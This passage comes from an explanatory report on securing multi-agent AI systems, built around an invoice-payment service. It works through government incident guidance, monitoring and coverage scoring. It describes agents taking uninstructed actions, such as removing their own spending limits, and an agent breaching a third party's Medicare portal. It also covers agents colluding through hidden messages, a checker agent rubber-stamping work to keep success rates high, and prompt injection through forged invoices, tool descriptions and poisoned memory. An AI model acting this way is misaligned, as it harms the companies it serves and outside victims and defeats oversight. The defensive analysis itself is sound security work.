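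The joint guide recommends flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. This could expose an agent that hides what it is doing, but it would not expose a deceived payment agent, which intends to pay the supplier and reports that it has.

The agencies also recommend using behavioural baselines during operation, but they warn in their chapter on risks that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour can miss an impostor using a trusted agent's identity.

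The evidence on detecting attacks spread over several agents is mostly expert judgement. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a NIST workshop held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The workshop identified a risk that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities would miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Participants discussed tracing activity across agents' workflows and recording more of the agents' reasoning. These views are plausible but are not measurements, and the six agencies give no detection rates with their monitoring advice.

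Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the invoice service makes 1,000 payments a month, two of them fraudulent, and a monitor catches 90% of frauds but also flags 2% of genuine payments. Staff would get about 20 false alarms a month and, on average, 1.8 real ones, so about 8% of alerts would be actual fraud. A rule specific to the fraud, such as stopping payments to accounts that nobody has confirmed, could produce far fewer alerts.

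### Human approval and approval fatigue

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which of a running system's actions need a person's approval. They should first rate each action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies' examples of actions that need approval are deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

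Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without looking. The agencies publish no test results on it, and Nguyen and colleagues' example of a five-agent workflow does not measure how often it happens. The UK NCSC makes the related point that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. These are good reasons to expect approval fatigue, but a company can't use them to work out how many requests its staff can handle.

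The approval rate is a poor measure of fatigue. If 5 of 1,000 requests are fraudulent, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of the requests and someone who never looks approves 100%. The company can learn more by planting harmless test requests with wrong account numbers among the real ones. If approvers stop 18 of 20 test requests in the first month and 9 of 20 in the sixth, they have probably become less careful. The bank connection must be unable to carry out a test request, even if someone approves it.

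A company can also reduce the number of requests by having the software approve payments that match the register and the purchase order, so that people review only the exceptions. This works only if the software's rules are right, because nobody will review the payments it approves.

### Automatic cut-offs, revocation and rollback

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from the NIST workshop that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, leaving no time for approval. The joint guide includes several ways to stop or reverse an agent's activity, but spreads them over the whole lifecycle.

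| Control | Where the joint guide puts it | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Operation | Unusual behaviour triggers an alert or a pause |
| Resource limits | Operation | Rate limits interrupt long-running tasks |
| Restricted permissions | Development | Rules automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly |
| Rollback | Development | Operators can return the system to a version that behaved well |
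| Less autonomy | Deployment | Operators withdraw access after failures |
| Revocation | Design, in an appendix | Extra rights end as soon as the sub-task is finished |

Somebody who read only the operation chapter would find the first two controls and could miss the rest.

The NIST workshop pointed out that shutting down one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. Its report calls for more work on credential revocation and on "authorization-scoped containment", which means basing containment on an agent's permissions instead of the computer it runs on. If the payment agent in the invoice service misbehaved, the company would need to stop transfers at the bank, revoke the agent's credential and any authority it had passed to other agents, and block changes to the shared memory. The company could then look for every payment that relied on a suspect memory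 entry.

Rolling back the agents to an earlier version does not remove a false account number from the memory, and the company may be unable to return to an earlier model if the provider has withdrawn it.

An attacker can also exploit automatic cut-offs. A hundred crude forged invoices sent in one morning could trigger a pause in payments and leave real suppliers unpaid. The company therefore needs a manual way to pay urgent invoices, with the same checks on account numbers.

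### Ten practices for incidents with rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance on agents that break out of their limits without being told to. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies write that it may also apply to deployers. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk explains. The news site CyberScoop calls the document the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used for model tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

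The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare (1 and 2), detect (3 and 4), respond (5 and 6), recover (7) and report (8 to 10). The table combines the agencies' text with summaries from the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Practice | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Minimal access; a list of permitted network destinations; communication between agents only through intended channels; a fast way to stop agents |
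| 2. Readiness of staff | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors and a channel for reports from affected third parties |
| 3. Monitoring | Set a boundary for each agent; monitor the model, harness, computer and network; plant "canaries" |
| 4. Securing the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; test the monitors with attacks |
| 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, including rejected tool calls; have people check key facts |
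| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials; remove hidden ways back in |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from verified versions; check that monitors and cut-offs work before restarting |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised; share timelines and transcripts |
| 9. Government | Meet legal duties to report; voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses |
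| 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

A canary is bait that no legitimate process uses. The owner of the invoice service could leave a fake bank key in a folder that its agents have no reason to open. Any attempt to use the key would be strong evidence that an agent or an intruder had opened the folder when it should not have. A canary rarely raises a false alarm, unlike a behavioural baseline, but it detects only the agents and intruders that try to use it.

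Practice 7 includes replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Because the agents can behave differently on each run, the company should run the replay many times. The National Law Review lists model weights, harness code and tool settings among the things to rebuild. The invoice service would need to add its shared memory to that list.

The practices apply to a narrower set of events than their title suggests. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. They treat actions caused by an adversary's prompt injection as instructed, so they do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident. It would probably be a control incident if the payment agent removed its own spending limit to clear a backlog, but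 not if it paid a criminal because of a hidden instruction in an attachment.

In a coverage check, the document therefore deserves little credit for addressing the causes of prompt injection and inter-agent manipulation. It deserves more for response, because revoking credentials and preserving logs help whatever the cause. Staff usually can't tell at the start whether an agent acted on its own or on an attacker's instructions, so they should stop the agent first and classify the incident later.

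Two of the document's three publishers, CISA and NSA, had co-written the joint guide with the Australian Signals Directorate months earlier, so the National Law Review is wrong to call the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about mitigating the risks of agentic AI. The lawyers who wrote the article are more persuasive when they predict that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

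### The Medicare breach and the objection about victims

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The case differs from the invoice service because the victim had not deployed the agent.

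Parnes (2026), the co-founder of a security vendor, argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December) that the October practices leave victims exposed. Parnes points out that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach.

The agencies' practices address harm to third parties. The agencies define a control incident to include actions that affect outsiders, such as compromising a third party's computer system. Practice 2 includes a channel for affected third parties to report an incident. Under practice 8, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party was not the final target.

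The objection is stronger if it concerns what victims can do for themselves. All these recommendations address the organisation responsible for the agent, and none is binding. A victim can ask for a transcript, but the recommendations give no right to one. The National Law Review's summary of practice 8 also gives no deadline in days, so it is unclear whether a notice after 84 days would be late. By comparison, a US Senate bill described by The Vanguard USA would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

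The table shows which advice would have applied to whom in the Medicare case.

| Party | Recommendation | Available in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as the agent's developer | Minimal access, monitoring and human approval before data leaves the network (joint guide) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Permitted network destinations, automatic shutdown and notice to affected parties (practices 1, 6 and 8) | No, published in October |
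| The portal's operator | Controls on its own agents (joint guide) | Yes, but irrelevant to somebody else's agent |
| The portal's operator | Ordinary access control, logging and incident response | Yes |
| The Australian government | Notice as an affected party (practice 8) | No, published in October |

Practice 9, on notifying government, would have helped Australia less than its title suggests, because the voluntary reports go to centres at NIST and NSA in the United States. As the victim, Australia would instead have had a claim to be notified under practice 8.

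Parnes counts the 84 days from the breach, so they include any time before OpenAI noticed it. If most of the delay came before detection, better monitoring under practice 3 would have shortened it. If OpenAI knew early and waited, practice 8 applies. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would help only in the second case.

Advice for organisations in the portal operator's position is beginning to appear. ASD's *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* is an alert with mitigation advice. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response. One part of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

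Until such guidance is complete, a victim depends mostly on its own security and on the honesty of the agent's developer. The reporting channel described in practice 2 helps a victim only if it has noticed the intrusion and knows whose agent was responsible. The portal's logs might contain only a network address and a series of valid-looking requests, with nothing to connect them to OpenAI.

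## Threats that the guidance leaves out or barely treats

The sixteen frameworks that Nguyen and colleagues scored are weakest on non-determinism and data leakage. Trust exploitation comes next, partly because it includes harmful behaviour that emerges when agents coordinate, for which there are few established remedies. A weakness in the guidance can take three forms:

- *Unnamed threat:* the guidance doesn't mention the threat, so a reader who relies on it may never look for it.
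- *Missing control:* the guidance describes the threat but recommends nothing specific against it.
- *Missing check:* the guidance recommends a control but gives no way to find out whether it works.

Coverage scores can reveal only the first two. A document can earn a 3 for a specific measure that nobody knows how to test.

### Non-determinism

Suppose a tester sends the invoice service an invoice without a purchase order number. The orchestrator has the records agent search by supplier and amount, finds no match and stops, so the test passes. On the next run, with the same invoice and no change to the system, the orchestrator accepts an order with a similar amount and pays the invoice.

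If the service makes this mistake in 2% of runs, one test has a 98% chance of missing it, and twenty independent tests have a 67% chance of all missing it. Testers would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, a company that receives 500 such invoices a year would wrongly pay about ten of them.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, identical prompts can lead to different actions because of random choices in the model, differences in the context window (the text the model can process at once) or changes in the environment. Repeating a test varies only the random choices. To reproduce a past failure, developers also need the memory entries and tool results that the agents received at the time, so the system has to save them.

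Three of the agencies' controls are relevant: explicit limits on what agents can plan, rollback to "known-good" behaviour, and redundant agents that check one another's outputs. The limits are the most useful for the invoice service. If ordinary software refuses every payment without a matching order number, those payments are blocked whatever the orchestrator chooses, and engineers can test the refusal like any other code.

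Non-determinism makes rollback harder to rely on, because an earlier version is known to be good only in the runs that somebody observed. The agencies also don't say how much variation is too much, so the gap in their guide is mainly a missing check. A company can set its own limit, but proving that a model meets it may be impractical. If a company handles 500 invoices a year and accepts one wrong payment, its limit is 0.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the service is within that limit would take about 1,500 test runs without a failure.

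### Data leaking between agents

Private data can reach the wrong people even when there is no attacker. Suppose a vendor runs the invoice service for Companies A and B, and an employee of Company A submits a medical bill for reimbursement.

*Context.* The email agent copies the whole bill into its summary. Every agent that reads the summary now has the diagnosis in its prompt and could repeat it in a message to a supplier. In a similar example from Nguyen and colleagues, a user asks for customer data and then for the quarter's revenue. An agent that takes the earlier request into account may combine the customer and financial tables, although the revenue question needed only a total.

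*Logs.* The agencies advise operators to log prompts. If a prompt contains a diagnosis, the log will too, and technical staff can read it there. The agencies restrict who may write to logs but give no specific advice on who may read them or on removing personal details first.

A cache stores recent results for reuse. If it looks up answers by the question alone, regardless of which company asked, Company B could ask for the account number of "supplier 118" and get Company A's answer. The agencies warn about cached permissions but not about cached data.

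In their guide, the agencies do not name leaks through logs or caches as threats, although their general advice on least privilege applies to both. They do name the sensitive data that collects in agents' prompts and stores. They recommend data loss prevention "specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours" to guard against leaks, but do not explain how to tune it or measure the result.

*Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Metin, Karaca and colleagues, 2026) describes two more specific proposals from the research literature. CAPRI uses a "gatekeeper" LLM to replace sensitive details with pseudonyms, and PrivacyAsst protects user data with cryptography. The gatekeeper is non-deterministic, so it may replace a name on one run and miss it on the next.

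The vendor can test for leaks by planting an invented diagnosis in Company A's data, running normal work for both companies, and then searching for the diagnosis in Company B's prompts, logs, cache and outputs. A match proves a leak, but finding no match is weaker evidence that the data stayed separate, because a model may have reworded the diagnosis.

### Harm from agents that are each acceptable alone

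Suppose the orchestrator resends an instruction if the payment agent doesn't confirm it within a minute, because messages sometimes get lost. The payment agent carries out every valid instruction it receives. Both rules are reasonable, and each agent would pass its own test, but if the bank takes 90 seconds to respond, the company pays the same €4,200 invoice twice.

The agencies describe a larger, hypothetical failure of this kind. A small flaw in orchestration makes agents keep replanning and handing one another vague subtasks, until the extra messages and tool calls overload the system. Some parts fail, agents invent the missing results, and other agents accept them. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which compromises another agent and exposes private data. The scenario shows why the agencies think analysing each component separately is not enough.

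They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that looks for harm in the way the parts of a system control one another. For the double payment, it would work like this:

1. *Name the loss.* The company pays money it doesn't owe.
2. *Map who controls what.* The orchestrator instructs the payment agent, which instructs the bank, and confirmations travel back.
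3. *Look for unsafe instructions.* An instruction can be unsafe because somebody gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. "Pay" is unsafe while the bank is still processing the same invoice.
4. *Find the cause.* The orchestrator can't tell a slow payment from a lost instruction.

One remedy is to give each payment a fixed identifier based on the invoice, and have the software at the bank connection block any payment whose identifier has already been sent. Ordinary software should create the identifier, because the orchestrator's model might treat a second attempt as a new payment and give it a new identifier.

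STPA depends on an accurate map of the system, which is hard to maintain when agents can create sub-agents or pick new tools while running. It also works less well when no single instruction looks unsafe. Metin and colleagues cite research on agents that collude by hiding messages in ordinary-looking content. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's proposed additions to OWASP's guide include the threat of a checking agent that approves everything to keep success rates high.

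Tests that deliberately cause failures can reveal some of these problems. A simulated bank that waits 90 seconds would expose the double payment, but only if a tester thought to make the bank slow. The agencies name the threat and recommend ways to analyse it, but they offer no way to tell whether an analysis has found enough of the dangerous combinations.

### What changed after March 2026

Several documents published since the comparison of the sixteen frameworks are relevant to these threats, including the agencies' guide and the October incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. According to the National Law Review, the incident practices list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents, so the double payment might qualify if it were serious enough.

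*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post on NIST's website, addressed identity and permissions later that month. Under its ten tenets, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot access.

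| Threat | Narrowed after March 2026 by | Gap that remains in these documents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism | The agencies' account of its causes and their limits on planning | Missing check: no acceptable failure rate |
| Leaks through context | The agencies' advice on data loss prevention; NIST's tenets on minimal access | Missing check: no test for data that a model repeats or rewords |
| Leaks through logs and caches | Minimal access, if the operator also applies it to logs and caches | Unnamed in the agencies' guide |
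| Harm from acceptable agents | The agencies' advice on STPA; the October practices on detection and response | Missing check: no measure of which combinations an analysis has missed |

The new documents name threats and recommend controls more than they provide checks. The tamper-evident record could make leaks worse if it contained private data that staff later needed to delete.

A company should also score OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* on these threats before concluding that any of the gaps exists across all guidance. NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. The new draft (Hamin, 2026, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*) is open for comment until 18 December 2026, so any scores based on it would be provisional.

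### Gaps that may not matter

Of the five items that none of the sixteen frameworks covers, three concern specialised planning methods. Monte Carlo tree search explores many possible sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones. Hierarchical task network planning breaks a task into smaller ones using a library of known methods.

Nguyen and colleagues write that the uncovered items are where new guidance is "most urgently needed", but this seems wrong for the planning items. Many agents, including those in the invoice service, choose one step at a time, so advice on tree search would not make them safer. Even in a system that uses tree search, a check on the final payment works regardless of how the planner chose it.

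Of the two remaining items, the exploitation of efficiency and resource limits matters more than the catch-all entry on trust. An attacker could send the invoice service huge attachments until it ran out of computing budget and stopped paying suppliers. The agencies' guide describes such "sponge attacks" and recommends rate limits, so it covers at least part of this item.

Some of the data leaks that the guidance barely covers also matter little to most companies, such as leaks through the memory of graphics processors and through traffic patterns at load balancers, which spread requests among servers. A cloud provider with many competing customers should take both seriously, but the vendor of the invoice service should first make sure that its cache keeps Company A's data separate from Company B's.

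Buyers may not be able to tell from outside whether a product uses a specialised planner, so they should still ask. If it doesn't, they can mark the planner items as not applicable and leave them out of the coverage calculation.

### New frameworks or extended ones

Experts disagree about whether these gaps call for new frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues argue that existing ones assume predictable control flow and fixed trust boundaries, and that agents break both assumptions. Their clearest example is "policy-level remote code execution", in which an attacker steers a model's decisions so that it runs code or changes settings with its own tools. This can happen even if the software has no flaw that would normally allow it, so a security team that looks only for flaws in code can miss the threat.

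Others have made similar criticisms. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told NIST that existing frameworks do not fully address agents, because attackers can target the agents as well as the systems around them (FDD, 2026). Melissa Ruzzi of the security vendor AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that NIST's December 2025 draft profile for AI lacked guidance on systems in which one AI directs another. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission is specific and relevant to any system with an orchestrator.

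The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI risks become harder to separate from other risks as companies build AI into ordinary work. An attack on the invoice service might begin with a stolen mailbox password and continue with a hidden instruction, and two separate security teams could each miss half of it. NIST similarly describes many of the identity problems with agents as decades old in a post from August 2026.

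Metin and colleagues propose one possible extension. They selected 30 peer-reviewed papers from 337 database records and applied the findings to the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide to managing security risks. The last column of the table shows their proposal applied to the invoice service.

| Function | Proposed extension for agents | Invoice service |
|---|---|---|
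| Govern | Turn policies into limits that software enforces | Software blocks payments to unregistered accounts |
| Identify | List models, knowledge bases and tools as assets | The shared memory is on the asset list |
| Protect | Give agents the fewest tools and permissions they need | The email agent cannot contact the bank |
| Detect | Learn normal patterns of tool calls and messages | Repeated payment instructions raise an alert |
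| Respond | Revoke particular tools or quarantine an agent | Staff disable transfers but keep reading invoices |
| Recover | Clean the memory or return to an earlier model | Staff remove a false account number and every note based on it |

The extension is easy to follow for a company that already uses the framework, but it synthesizes other people's research without testing whether the result protects anyone. Metin and colleagues say it needs empirical validation before it could inform an official NIST profile for agents.

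Non-determinism is the strongest argument for a new framework. An agent can fail a test it passed earlier even if nobody has changed the software, and the extended framework has no rule for repeating tests. But an existing framework could add one modeled on factory inspection. Factories that can't inspect every item test a random sample and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. A similar rule for agents would set a minimum number of runs and a maximum number of failures.

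Extending established practice works better for data leakage. NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, already includes controls for protecting logs from unauthorised access and for preventing unintended transfers of information through shared resources. Applied properly, these cover the diagnosis in the log and the answer in Company B's cache. Leakage through an agent's context is harder to prevent, because access control can determine whether an agent may read the medical bill but not which details its model will repeat. Information-flow control, which also predates LLM agents, can help with that.

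When agents that are acceptable alone cause harm together, established practices fit some cases better than others. STPA and the fixed payment identifier both come from established engineering, but the usual control against collusion suits agents less well. Companies usually limit collusion among employees by dividing a sensitive task between two people, assuming that both are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way. Two agents that run on the same model may share the same weakness, so dividing the task between them gives less protection.

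Judging by these three cases, extending existing frameworks is the better default for controls, but threat lists and tests need more agent-specific content. The two sides are also closer than they first appear, since the agencies admit that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents and that existing threat lists may miss attacks unique to agents.

### NIST's work on agent standards

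NIST has several projects under way that could close some of these gaps. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published on 8 January 2026, asks which threats affect multi-agent systems but not single agents, and where existing security practice may be unsuitable. It also covers harm from models that nobody has compromised. But the question on multi-agent threats is not among the nine that NIST prioritized for respondents with little time. The study by Nguyen and colleagues was a response to this request.

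In February, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched a wider programme to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The plans in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) include analyses of gaps in standards, as well as security evaluations that consumers could use to compare products. These evaluations could supply some of the missing checks if they report results from repeated runs and test agents together.

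The identity project began with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which NIST asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing identity standards might need to change. According to Biometric Update, the paper drew more than 600 responses, which shaped the ten tenets. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them.

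Control overlays would be the most direct way to extend established practice. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an overlay adapts a general set of controls to a particular use, adding controls and guidance where needed. An overlay for multi-agent systems could, for example, adapt the general control on shared resources by specifying how to separate customers' data in prompts, memories and caches.

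That overlay does not exist yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases. Only the overlay for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, has an outline. The page was last updated on 20 October 2026, to announce the project's new name.

| NIST project | Published steps | Planned output |
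|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Questions in January 2026; comments closed on 9 March | Voluntary guidelines on agent security |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launch in February 2026 | Gap analyses, guidelines and security evaluations |
| Agent identity project | Concept paper in February 2026; ten tenets in October | Demonstrations and a practice guide |
| Control overlays | Concept paper in August 2025; outline for predictive AI in January 2026 | Overlays for five uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems |

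Until the multi-agent overlay appears, a company can write a small one of its own. For the invoice service, it could add three requirements to the general controls: a maximum failure rate over a stated number of runs, a search of every log and cache for planted private data, and a test of all the agents running together while the bank responds slowly.

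## A worked check of one system

The company that owns the invoice service can now run the whole check on it. This example uses the basic version of the service, in which nobody approves payments before they go out. It scores two documents: the guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI* catalogue.

### Six threats and their phases

The list groups attacks by where the attacker gets in, so "harmful payment call" covers a forged invoice that causes a false payment within the same task. "Poisoned memory" covers a false note that affects a later, genuine invoice.

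| Threat | Enters | Can be stopped | Shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payment call | Design, when the transfer tool accepts any account | Design: narrow the tool. Development: test with forged invoices. Deployment: set limits at the bank. Operation: approve payments | Development, in tests; otherwise operation |
| Poisoned tool description | Development, when somebody connects the tool; operation, if the provider changes the text | Development: rewrite the description. Deployment: accept only approved text. Operation: review changes | Development, if payments differ with and without the tool; otherwise operation |
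| Forged message between agents | Design, when agents accept messages without proof of the sender | Design: authenticate messages. Development: test with forgeries. Operation: block unknown agents | Development, in tests; operation, in the logs |
| Valid message from a compromised agent | Design, when agents trust one another's content | Design: check content against an independent source. Development: test with one hostile agent. Operation: isolate the agent | Development, in tests; otherwise operation, often after a loss |
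| Poisoned shared memory | Design, when the payment agent may rely on the email agent's notes | Design: restrict what memory accepts. Development: build and test the checks. Operation: restore clean entries | Development, in tests; otherwise operation |
| Different decisions on identical invoices | Design, when the model chooses its own steps | Design: fix the order of steps. Development: repeat tests and correct failures | Development, in repeated tests; operation, in the logs |

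This gives 18 cells to score: five in design, six in development, two in deployment and five in operation.

### The scores

The agencies arrange their advice by phase, while OWASP labels its measures proactive, reactive or detective. Those labels do not correspond to phases. For example, OWASP lists user approval of financial tool calls as reactive, although the approval comes before the call. The table below places each measure in the phase when someone has to act on it.

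A score of 3 on the three-point scale here requires a passage that names the thing at risk, such as a payment or a memory entry, and gives a concrete measure to protect it. If nobody has read the relevant text, the cell stays blank, because a 1 would record a gap that nobody has checked for. The column for OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* would therefore start blank.

The scores are judgements made for this example, not ratings by the publishers.

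| Threat | Phase | Six agencies | OWASP catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payment call | Design | 2: minimum permissions; approval of decisions | 2: validate tool calls before they run |
| | Development | 2: verify that tool use follows security policy | 1: no test of harmful calls |
| | Deployment | 2: deny lists and safety policies at the tool's interface | 2: limits on the rate of tool calls |
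| | Operation | 2: human approval of high-impact actions | 3: user approval of financial tool calls |
| Poisoned tool description | Development | 3: standard format without persuasive language | 3: clean and validate tool metadata |
| | Deployment | 2: list of approved tools and versions | 3: sign tool definitions |
| | Operation | 2: check tool responses for malicious instructions | 2: watch tools for sudden changes in capability |
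| Forged message | Design | 3: mutual TLS; integrity and freshness checks | 3: authenticate and encrypt all messages between agents |
| | Development | 2: simulations such as multi-agent red teaming | 1: no test with forged messages |
| | Operation | 3: compare the agent registry with the running agents | 3: log messages and flag abnormal requests |
| Valid message from a compromised agent | Design | 2: strict boundaries at handoffs | 2: "multi-agent validation protocols", without details |
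| | Development | 2: simulations such as multi-agent red teaming | 2: regular red teaming |
| | Operation | 2: lower the trust score of an agent that behaves oddly | 3: isolate the agent and revoke its privileges |
| Poisoned shared memory | Design | 2: consider how far to trust each data source | 3: store lasting memories only from trusted sources |
| | Development | 2: general input checks | 3: external validation before a lasting memory change |
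| | Operation | 2: monitor memory use | 3: restore an earlier, validated state |
| Different decisions | Design | 2: explicit control flows | 1: describes fixed workflows without recommending them |
| | Development | 2: sample several responses to one prompt | 1: no repeated runs |

Some scores are debatable. The agencies require approval for high-impact actions, which clearly include bank transfers, but none of their examples is a payment, so another scorer could reasonably give that passage a 3.

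OWASP recommends monitoring whether agents decide similar cases consistently. This recommendation gets no credit in the table because monitoring would help staff notice the problem in operation, not stop it. OWASP also treats contradictory decisions as a possible sign of manipulation, but the invoice service can make them without an attacker.

### Coverage by phase

For the two documents together, each cell takes the higher of their scores.

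| Phase | Agencies, 2 or 3 | OWASP, 2 or 3 | Together, 2 or 3 | Agencies, only 3 | OWASP, only 3 | Together, only 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Development | 6/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Deployment | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Operation | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| All cells | 18/18 (100%) | 14/18 (78%) | 18/18 (100%) | 3/18 (17%) | 9/18 (50%) | 9/18 (50%) |

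The agencies' guide covers more cells if a score of 2 is enough, but OWASP's catalogue covers far more if only a 3 counts. The agencies' guide has no 3 in any cell where OWASP's catalogue lacks one. It does add general advice in four cells where OWASP has almost none, two on testing and two on differing decisions.

The 100% figure depends on how strict the scorer is. A stricter scorer might give a 1 to the agencies' general input checks and to both of their passages on differing decisions. The agencies' coverage would then fall to 15 of 18 cells (83%). The two documents together would cover 16 (89%), missing two cells that both concern differing decisions.

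The 100% score is also odd because the document's publishers advise against this use. Besides limiting agents to low-risk tasks, the agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The score measures only the document's advice on the six threats, not whether the service is a good idea.

### Weighting by possible loss

Suppose the company estimates how much each threat could cost before staff notice:

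- *Valid message from a compromised agent:* €100,000, because the agent could alter several invoices.
- *Harmful payment call:* €50,000, the largest usual invoice.
- *Forged message:* €50,000, for the same reason.
- *Poisoned shared memory:* €30,000, a month of one supplier's invoices.
- *Poisoned tool description:* €10,000, because the tool affects only foreign payments.
- *Different decisions:* €10,000, because the money usually goes to a real supplier who can return it.

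The table weights each threat by its loss, uses both documents together and counts only scores of 3.

| Phase | Unweighted | Weighted by loss |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2/5 (40%) | €80,000 of €240,000 (33%) |
| Development | 2/6 (33%) | €40,000 of €250,000 (16%) |
| Deployment | 1/2 (50%) | €10,000 of €60,000 (17%) |
| Operation | 4/5 (80%) | €230,000 of €240,000 (96%) |

Direct guidance on the expensive threats is mostly for the operation phase, which is late for a service that sends money. Compromised agents and poisoned memory account for €130,000 of the €230,000 covered in that phase. The direct measures against them are to isolate the agent and restore the memory, but staff might not do either until after a payment has gone out.

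Halving the estimated loss from a compromised agent changes the weighted figures to 42% for design, 20% for development and 95% for operation. Deployment stays at 17%, and the overall pattern is the same.

If a score of 2 counts as coverage, the combined result is 100% in every phase with or without weighting, and weighting can't correct scores that are too generous.

### From gaps to decisions

For each threat, the company can add a control, narrow an agent's permissions, keep a person in the step or decide not to deploy.

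| Threat | Remaining gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful payment call | No direct measure before operation | *Narrow permissions:* the transfer tool accepts only a purchase order number and takes the account from the supplier register |
| Poisoned tool description | A false description in neutral language can pass the checks | *Narrow permissions:* the payment agent gets no outside tools |
| Forged message | No specific test | *Add a control:* the payment agent rejects unsigned, altered and repeated messages, and testers try all three |
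| Valid message from a compromised agent | No independent check of the content | *Keep a person:* an employee phones the supplier before any account in the register changes |
| Poisoned shared memory | None in the scores, but no measure of how many false entries get through | *Add a control:* software holds entries that differ from the register, and testers count the misses |
| Different decisions | No acceptable failure rate | *Do not deploy:* staff handle all invoices without a matching purchase order |

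The decisions depend on one another. Once the transfer tool takes account numbers from the register, an attacker has more reason to change the register, so the phone call becomes more important. The agents must also have no write access to the register.

None of these decisions raises the coverage scores, because the scores describe the guidance documents. The company has to test the service again to find out whether it has become safer.

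### Starting from the harm: MATRA

A coverage check begins with documents. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, instead begin with the harm a particular system could cause. Their method, published in May 2026, adapts NIST's general guide to risk assessment and has four steps:

1. *Analyse the system.* The analyst draws how data moves through it, lists the assets that need protection and marks the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts.
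2. *Assess the impact.* The system's owner rates the damage as low, moderate or high if each asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The analyst also selects the threat sources, which include accidents as well as attackers with a motive and a way in.
3. *Build attack trees.* Each tree starts with one harm and divides it into objectives that must all succeed. Under each objective come techniques, taken from catalogues such as OWASP's and MITRE's, and then the concrete routes in this system.
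4. *Calculate the risk.* Each route gets a likelihood based on the attacker's skill and the existing controls. An objective is as likely as its easiest route, and the harm is as likely as its hardest objective.

In symbols:

likelihood of harm = minimum over objectives (maximum over routes)

risk = likelihood × impact

Both factors run from 1 (low) to 3 (high), so the risk runs from 1 to 9.

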